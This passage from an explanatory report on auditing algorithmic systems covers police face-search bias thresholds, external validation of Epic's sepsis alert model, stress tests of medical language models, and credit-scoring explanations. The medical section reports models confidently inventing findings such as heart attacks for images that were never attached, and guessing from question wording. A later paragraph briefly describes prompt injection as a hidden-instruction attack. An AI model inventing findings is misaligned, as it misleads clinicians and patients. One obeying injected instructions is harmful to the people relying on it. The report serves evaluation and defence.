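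Even with that figure, somebody would have had to decide how many false leads to accept for each correct one. A low threshold helps victims whose cases would otherwise stay unsolved, but the false leads point to people with a photograph in the database, including some whom no court ever convicted. Officers who need leads have a reason to prefer a low threshold, so it makes sense to involve someone outside the police in the decision.

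The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the published figures strongly suggest it was 0.80 or below, where the gaps between groups are large. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the rate is 97.4% at 0.85 and reaches 99% only at 0.80 or below.

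The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office received the draft. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, because the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The elected commissioners who oversee the forces were harsher. They criticised the use of the software without adequate safeguards and attributed the lack of known harm to individuals to luck more than design, in a statement from their association (APCC, 2025).

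### Human review and the 2026 inspection

The Home Office's main defence is that people, not software, make the decisions. It says a trained operator and an investigating officer have always had to check every possible match. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of this. The Home Office also said the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results only "in a limited set of circumstances".

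Those circumstances include any search for a person who is not in the database. Such searches are unlikely to be rare when police do not know who they are looking for. Human reviewers can catch many of the resulting errors, but the task is difficult because the software has picked the most similar faces out of millions. The laboratory did not test the reviewers, so its figures do not measure how many false matches they stop.

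As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to Wilding and Boffey. Nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match.

At the Home Office's request, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, examined how forces and the National Crime Agency used these searches, and it published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match without enough further checks, a danger Dutch inspectors also saw with OXREC. This weakens the Home Office's defence, although it does not show how often review failed.

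The inspectors also found gaps in the records of searches. Without a record, nobody can later establish why a person became a suspect, and the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weaker evidence that the searches did no harm. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which puts the people in them at risk of a false match.

The 74% is far above the 14% police recorded during the brief trial of the higher threshold. If the two figures count results the same way, forces had not returned to that threshold.

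The ICO's own audits found similar weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied with data protection rules less well in retrospective searches than in live ones. The ICO asked for senior oversight, better records, and checks on accuracy and bias.

### The replacement

The Home Office has bought new software from the French company Idemia after an open competition that included tests of the bidders' algorithms. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) then evaluated the software. Officials told Wilding and Boffey that it had "no statistically significant bias".

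This claim depends on the threshold and on the size of the test. The old software also showed no statistically significant gap in false positives at 0.85, even though the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for Black men. With a few hundred volunteers, a test can miss a small gap that would matter over 290,000 searches a year. In 2025 the Home Office said, more cautiously, that police could use the new software at settings with no significant variation between groups, so the result applies only if forces use those settings.

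Police are not yet using the replacement across the country. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces can introduce it from 2027. The announcement calls the software "without bias", which is a stronger claim than finding no statistically significant difference.

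The government also plans to make clear in law that police technologies need rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using a technology. The testing duty would have to cover changes of threshold as well as new software, because in 2024 the police reversed their main correction for bias without changing the software.

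## Robustness testing: hospital sepsis alerts and medical language models

The National Physical Laboratory tested police face-search software with sharp photographs, although officers often have only blurred CCTV stills. A robustness test can measure how much such a difference affects the results. Testers can use data from new places and times, make harmless changes to the input, or attack the system.

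| Test | Test cases | Measurements | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New places and times | Records from another hospital or a later year | AUC, calibration, and error rates at the threshold in use | Performance falls below a level set in advance |
| Harmless changes | Copies of ordinary cases with a change that should not affect the answer | Share of answers that change, and drop in accuracy | Answers change more often than when the tester runs the same case twice |
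| Deliberate attack | Inputs designed to cause a particular error | Share of attempts that succeed, and the effort they take | A realistic attacker could cause serious harm |

A system that performs well at a new hospital may still fail when someone rewords a question, so assessors need to test the two separately.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems. The company also offers a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, released in 2018.

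An external validation is a test on data from an organisation that took no part in developing the system. OXREC, for example, needed one when it moved from Swedish prisoners to Dutch suspects. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

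The researchers then counted alerts at a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended:

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had re-examined patients every time the score exceeded 6, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find each case of sepsis developing in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

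Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed. An alert could have made the most difference to patients whose antibiotics were late, and the model flagged 183 of them, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had defined it by billing codes, which hospitals apply differently. The Michigan team combined the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

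Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, and the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. An antibiotic order can signal that a doctor already suspects an infection, so including it improves the model's AUC but gives the doctor no new information. The Michigan team therefore excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

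A later study of 77,000 adults, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured this effect directly. The AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 using only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, using only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

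Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version also performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

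Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team but not for ordinary ward staff, and had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but it would have missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on it.

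### What later tests found for the revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees. Hospitals can retrain it on data from their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had retrained the model. To compare them, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

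| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

At every site, the new version was better than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also depended much less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only scores from before the first relevant test or antibiotic order. But thresholds differed so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan.

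The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour without a blood count, because the model needs one to make a reliable prediction that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught there from 60% to about 42%.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, in which the software calculated scores that staff did not see. The same scores had an AUC of 0.85 under the CDC's definition of sepsis, 0.89 under the definition common in research and 0.94 under one based on US hospital quality reporting.

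The mix of patients also affected the AUC. Most visits in the test ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Under the research definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The high overall figure partly reflects how easy it is to tell a patient with a minor complaint from a very sick one.

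A third choice is whether to judge the model by hospital stay or by individual prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both for 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, using the revised model without local retraining. Judged by one high score per stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for each true one. When the researchers checked repeatedly whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

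The calculation per stay makes the model look better because it uses the patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis and leaves out earlier false alarms, which staff also have to deal with. In the four-system study, the AUC per prediction was higher, at 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, possibly because those hospitals had retrained the model.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff, a practice Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a correct alert a few hours later. A hospital should therefore test the model together with its alert settings.

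TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, which is a fair objection for hospitals that have upgraded.

### How the base rate changes an alert's value

Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 12% of the other patients, roughly the revised model's results in Oregon. If these rates stay the same in groups of 10,000 patients with different base rates, precision falls with the base rate, as it did for the tax office's software:

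| Base rate | Sepsis cases | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Patients examined per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 600 | 360 | 1,128 | 24% | 4 |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 1,176 | 9% | 11 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | 1,194 | 2% | 41 |

The number of true alerts falls with the number of cases, but the number of false alerts hardly changes because almost everyone in each group does not have sepsis. A nurse who finds sepsis after one alert in four will probably keep responding, but after 40 false alarms in a row, the nurse may start to ignore the alerts.

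In practice, the model's error rates also differ between hospitals. MetroHealth had the lowest base rate of the four systems but a precision of 20%, because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of its patients without sepsis. A hospital therefore cannot predict its own precision from its base rate and another hospital's error rates.

A shorter time window lowers the base rate in the same way, because fewer patients develop sepsis in the next four hours than during a whole stay. At Michigan, the revised model produced 8 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed during the rest of the stay, 35 for each case within the next 12 hours and 69 for each case within the next four.

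### Stress tests of medical language and image models

Language models can take medical exams, so testers can change a question and see whether the answer changes. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this at Microsoft Research with six models. They used multiple-choice questions with medical images from sets named after two journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. For 175 of the NEJM questions, clinicians had agreed that the image was necessary. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 were:

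| Change | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the image, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove a necessary image | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Reorder the options, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Reorder the options, without image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Replace all four wrong options, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
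| Replace all four wrong options, without image | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Swap the image for one that fits a wrong option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

If an image needed to answer a question is removed, the model should respond that the image is missing. Random guessing among five options would give 20% accuracy, so GPT-5's 37.7% without the image suggests that it used clues in the wording or had seen the questions in training. Its accuracy without the image fell to 20% when the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, so the familiar set of options had apparently helped it guess.

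GPT-4o, an older model, had the worst score without the images, only 3.4%, because it often refused to answer. Refusing was the safer behaviour, although the instructions discouraged it by telling the models to reply only with an option.

Reordering the options did little harm when the image was present. Three of the five models tested gained two to five percentage points, one barely changed and one lost about three. GPT-5's gain amounts to eight questions, which could be chance. Accuracy stays the same if 20 answers become wrong and 20 others become right, so a tester should count the answers that change as well as the correct ones.

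Swapping the image changed the correct answer, so a model that used the new image should have changed its answer too. GPT-5 lost 32 points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 33. The researchers acknowledge that some of the loss may have come from harder replacement images.

Gu and colleagues also combined the first five tests into one robustness score. The score counts a loss of accuracy after an image is removed as fragility, even when the question cannot be answered without the image, so a model that relied properly on images would lose points. The separate results are more useful because readers can compare each one with what the model should have done.

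Tests with text-only questions show similar weaknesses. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 68 questions, and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. The drop in accuracy ranged from 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 (93% to 84%) to 38 for Llama 3.3 70B (81% to 43%). The two models built for step-by-step reasoning had the smallest drops.

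The kind of change also matters. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) covers small models, which lost at most about two points on average when the testers replaced medical terms with everyday words, and seven to eight points when they inserted false statements.

### Do current models still fail?

The image problem persisted in the next generation of models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six sets of questions about images and videos. Without the images and videos, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat both the leading models and radiologists on new questions from the same set, so a high score on that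 set is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

In a separate test, the researchers asked the models about images they had not attached, without further instructions. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's invented findings included heart attacks and skin cancer. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, such a model could produce an alarming diagnosis without anyone noticing that the image is missing.

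Models from 2026 also remained sensitive to the order of evidence. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of facts. After each fact, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. Reordering the facts that came before the evidence was sufficient changed the outcome in 29–53% of cases across nine models.

Much of this may come from answering too early. A model that answers after five facts has received different evidence in each order, so a different diagnosis is not surprising. But outcomes also differed in many cases where the model answered only after it had the same sufficient evidence in both orders.

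In a further comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, changed its outcome in 44.5% of cases. That figure includes switches between answering and not answering, and the model had left 59.8% of the original cases unanswered, so 44.5% is not the rate at which it gave conflicting diagnoses.

Feng and colleagues then added software that supplies reference material and accepts a diagnosis only after a separate check of the evidence. Opus 4.8's rate of changed outcomes fell to 2.9%, and its accuracy rose from 34% to 85%, counting unanswered cases as errors. A hospital should therefore test the complete product it plans to use, including any software around the model. It also needs to repeat the tests for a newer model, whose weaknesses may differ.

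### Deliberate attacks

In an attack test, the tester acts as an opponent with a goal, such as hiding a tumour on a scan or getting a false diagnosis into a patient's file. The assessor decides what the opponent knows about the system, which inputs they can change and how many attempts are realistic. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads.

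Average accuracy is a poor measure here, because an attacker looks for the rare inputs that work. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and an attacker can make 10,000 attempts, some will almost certainly succeed. The tester reports how many attempts succeeded, how much effort they took and what harm they could do. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a more skilled attacker might have succeeded.

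Ordinary errors, such as copying a finding from the wrong file, can expose some of the same weaknesses as deliberately planted findings, and they also put patients at risk. When Feng and colleagues inserted misleading findings into their cases, strongly misleading ones lowered accuracy by up to 27 points more than weakly misleading ones.

### Monitoring after release

A model can become less accurate after release even if nobody changes it, because patients, equipment and medical practice change. This gradual loss of performance is called drift. Hospitals can track three sets of figures to detect it:

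- the inputs, such as the share of patients with a blood count in the first hour
- the outputs, such as the distribution of scores and the number of alerts
- the results, such as precision, missed cases, AUC and calibration.

A model's inputs and outputs are available immediately, so they give the earliest warning. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first model before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Alerts rose by 43% in the early months of the pandemic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*. The model may have mistaken COVID-19 for sepsis, or the patients may have been sicker. Finding out which would require comparing the alerts with the patients' diagnoses.

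A jump like this should trigger a retest, as should a new model version, a different threshold, a change in laboratory equipment or record-keeping, or the model's introduction on another ward. A hospital can also set limits in advance that trigger a retest, such as a fall in precision from 20% to 15%, and retest on a fixed schedule to catch changes too slow to cross a limit.

At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week for 24 weeks and found no drift. With about 243 sepsis cases a week, they had enough data for a useful estimate. The group's two smallest hospitals had about four cases a week between them, so a weekly AUC there would mostly reflect chance. Small hospitals have to combine months of data, so they find faults later.

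The true outcome can also take time to establish. Doctors may need days to determine whether a patient had sepsis, and billing codes arrive after discharge. For a score like OXREC, the wait is up to two years. By then, the organisation may have used a faulty model on thousands of people.

A sepsis alert can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If the alerts prompt early antibiotics that prevent sepsis in five of them, the records show 15 cases, and the model's precision appears to be 15% instead of 20%.

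Alerts can also add false sepsis cases to the records. The research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if the patient's organs were failing and a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. If this happens to ten of the 100 patients, the records show 25 cases, and a real decline in accuracy could go unnoticed.

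Wong, Currey and colleagues faced this problem because staff could see the revised model's alerts. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the model's introduction. This makes a large distortion less likely, but effects in opposite directions could still cancel out.

A silent test avoids the problem because a hidden score cannot influence treatment. It works best before a hospital introduces a model, because staff who already rely on the alerts cannot easily give them up. Once the model is in use, the hospital could withhold alerts for a random sample of patients and compare outcomes, but this is hard to justify if doctors believe the alerts save lives.

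## Explainability audits: credit scoring

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, known in court as CK, wanted an explanation of that single result, whereas robustness tests measure a system's performance over many cases. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading judgment on what such an explanation must contain.

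Dun & Bradstreet, which had calculated the score, told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and argued that disclosing more would reveal a trade secret. The information it sent her also indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had told her too little, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK challenged the city's decision, and another court asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert included her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

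### What the court required

Under the GDPR, people have a right to an explanation when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice held that the explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It must also be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let people contest the decision. A company cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complex.

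Providing a formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either to understand the decision. OXREC's published formula, which has one exponent inside another, would probably fail this test too. The court suggested that telling CK how much different data would have changed the result might be enough, but left that decision to the court in Vienna.

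Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the calculation behind the refusal if it differed from the one the company had described to CK. As with OXREC, an auditor should first check that the explanation matches the calculation in use.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the EU Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

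The company that calculates a score often leaves the decision to someone else, as Dun & Bradstreet did. According to an article on Mondaq, the court held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score still counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

### Readable models and local approximations

Some models, such as a scorecard that adds up points or a decision tree with a few branches, need no separate explanation because people can read them. For other models, developers use post-hoc explanations, which separate software produces by studying the model's inputs and outputs. The main kinds are local approximations, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations.

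The following invented credit score is simple enough that an auditor can check explanations of its decisions by hand. Every applicant starts with 500 points and gets one more for every €20 of monthly income. The lender subtracts 50 points for each payment the applicant missed in the past year. It subtracts another 60 from anyone who has missed a payment and earns less than €2,000 a month. It accepts applicants with 500 points or more.

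An applicant who earns €1,800 and has missed two payments gets 500 + 90 − 100 − 60 = 430 points, so the lender refuses her. Anyone with the rules can see why, but suppose an auditor can only enter data and read the scores.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), approximates the credit model near one applicant's case with a simpler model, usually a weighted sum. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and gets the credit model's score for each. It then fits the simpler model to these scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and reports the simpler model's weights as the explanation.

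The result depends on how far the copies may differ from the applicant. Suppose they all have two missed payments and equal weight in the calculation. If their incomes lie between €1,700 and €1,900, LIME estimates that another €100 of income adds 5 points. If their incomes are spread evenly from €1,400 to €2,200, some copies avoid the 60-point deduction, and the estimate rises to about 13 points. Both figures describe the same model and applicant, so an auditor needs to know the income range before relying on either.

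### Shapley values by hand

SHAP, now one of the most common explanation methods, divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They based it on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members.

For input i, the Shapley value is

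φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the score of someone with the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference values for the rest. The factorials make the result an average over every order in which the inputs could change from the reference values to the applicant's.

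Take as the reference someone who earns €3,000 and has missed no payments. The model gives these scores:

| | No missed payments | Two missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €3,000 | 650 | 550 |
| Income of €1,800 | 590 | 430 |

With two inputs there are two possible orders, and each has a weight of ½:

| | Effect of income | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income changes first | 590 − 650 = −60 | 430 − 590 = −160 |
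| Missed payments change first | 430 − 550 = −120 | 550 − 650 = −100 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −90 | −130 |

The two values add up to −220, the whole difference between 650 and 430. The extra 60-point deduction applies only when there is both a low income and a missed payment, so the method assigns half of it to each.

Calculating the values exactly takes much longer for models with more inputs. Fifteen inputs, as in Amsterdam's Smart Check, have 32,768 possible sets, so software often uses a sample of them or shortcuts that suit one type of model. It also usually averages over many reference people instead of using one. Some of the resulting combinations may be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The model's scores for such people may be meaningless, but they still affect the result.

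### A counterfactual for the same applicant

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The method searches for the smallest change in the inputs that moves the score across the threshold.

With an income of €2,000, the refused applicant would have had 500 + 100 − 100 = 500 points, and the lender would have accepted her despite her two missed payments. With one missed payment instead of two, she would have had 480 points and still been refused, but with none she would have had 590.

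The Shapley values suggest that missed payments mattered more than income, yet a €200 rise in income is enough to reverse the decision. These results are compatible because the Shapley values explain the difference between this applicant's score and the reference person's, while the counterfactual describes a change that would lead to acceptance. The applicant can use the Shapley values to see what counted against her and the counterfactual to prepare a new application.

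A rejected applicant usually has several counterfactuals, and choosing between them takes judgement. No formula can settle whether an extra €200 of income is a smaller change than two fewer missed payments. A pensioner may be unable to earn more, and nobody can undo a missed payment. But if the lender recorded both missed payments by mistake, the second counterfactual is the useful one, because the applicant can ask for a correction. The lender may also change its model before the applicant returns, so it should say whether it will still approve an applicant who makes the stated change.

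### Tests of fidelity, stability and agreement

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes the model. It matters because a plausible post-hoc explanation can hide what the model's decisions are based on. A counterfactual is easy to test, because the auditor can enter the changed data into the system in use and see whether the decision changes. For LIME, the auditor can create new, slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and compare the scores from LIME's simple model with those from the real one. For a list of important inputs, the auditor can replace each input with a typical value and check whether the inputs at the top of the list change the score most.

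In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised a more drastic test for methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image model to its answer. They replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. An explanation that depended on the model should then have changed completely. For some methods it did, but Guided Backpropagation, for example, still highlighted much the same outlines.

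They also trained models on pictures with shuffled labels. These models memorised the training pictures, reaching over 95% accuracy on them, but did no better than chance on new ones. Some methods again produced highlights similar to those for a properly trained model. The highlights followed the edges of the objects, so a person could easily have found them convincing.

A credit auditor could run a similar test by shuffling the records of who repaid, retraining the model and comparing the reasons given to applicants before and after. If most of the reasons stay the same, they do not reflect what the model learned about repayment. If they change, that is weaker evidence that they are accurate, since an explanation can change along with the model and still be wrong.

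Stability means that similar applicants get similar explanations, and that the same applicant gets the same explanation each time. LIME can fail the second part because it creates its copies at random. A sudden change in the explanation is sometimes correct, though, because the score itself has jumped. In the invented score, an applicant with two missed payments and an income of €1,999 has a Shapley value of −80 for income. At €2,000, the value is −50, because the 60-point deduction no longer applies. The score also rises by 60 points, which suggests a problem with the lender's rule. An auditor should therefore check whether the score jumps too before concluding that the explanation is wrong.

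Auditors can also compare explanation methods. Suppose one method lists income, debt and account age as the main factors, in that order, and another lists income, missed payments and debt. They share two of three factors, but only income has the same rank in both. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues used measures like these to compare six methods on four data sets, one of them about credit, and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had met such disagreements in their daily work, and many practitioners resolved them by rules of thumb, such as relying on the method they liked best.

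A lender that can choose an explanation method after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the reasons it prefers. It can prevent this by setting the method and its settings before it scores anyone. The auditor still has to compare each method's explanations with the model, because the auditor can't tell from a disagreement which method is wrong, and two methods can agree because they share a flaw.

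### Do explanations help people spot errors?

An explanation can be faithful to the model but of little use to the person who receives it. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. They showed 8,860 adults five invented credit decisions and paid them for each one they judged correctly. Two decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals, each with a different cause: false data about the applicant, too much weight on one factor, or failure to consider a relevant factor.

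The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the share of correct judgements for each, and the share of participants who felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision:

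| | Data | Factors | Data and factors | Data, factors and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| False data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Confident participants | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People who saw more of the algorithm's logic were more confident but made more mistakes. They may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sensible. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant with an income of £180,000 because it looked only at debt collection accounts, and 41% of the people who saw the exact rule accepted this refusal.

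The overall result depends on the mix of errors. If all three wrongful refusals had involved false data, the list of factors would have performed slightly better than the list of data. The algorithm was a simple decision tree, and the applicants were imaginary. A real applicant knows their own finances and has more reason to look closely. Every participant received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the four was better than none.

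The study by Belton and colleagues is still good evidence that lenders should not test explanations by asking customers whether they like them. More than 90% of participants in every group called the information helpful. Belton and colleagues cite earlier work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, who also found that extra information could make a model's mistakes harder to detect. A lender could run a similar test on its own letters by planting known errors in sample cases and counting how many people find them. The same test would suit explanations that a language model writes.

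### The US duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning was common. Lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons or how to obtain them. This requirement covers decisions by people as well as software, unlike the European right to an explanation. Regulation B, as quoted on BankersOnline, does not allow a lender to say only that an applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

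*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official commentary on the regulation, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually used. A lender must name a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if that factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

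These letters are easier to produce than the explanation CK was entitled to, but less informative. An applicant who reads "income" learns which record to check, but not whether an extra €200 or €2,000 would have been enough.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below applicants as a whole. Traditional scorecards give each factor its own points, so the comparison is simple. When factors interact, as in the invented score, the lender first has to divide the points between them, for example by using Shapley values.

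The reasons given in a refusal letter can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the reference person used earlier, who earns €3,000 and has missed no payments, is typical of all applicants. The main reason for the refusal is then missed payments (−130), followed by income (−90). Now suppose the typical person who only just passed also earns €3,000 but has missed three payments, for a score of exactly 500. Compared with that person, the refused applicant has Shapley values of −120 for income and +50 for missed payments, so her payment record counts in her favour and income is the only reason for the refusal. An auditor should check which comparison the lender uses and whether it uses the same one for every applicant.

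Lenders often choose their reasons for denying credit from a standard checklist. Under the CFPB's instructions for its sample forms, ticking the closest item is not enough if the lender used a different factor. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

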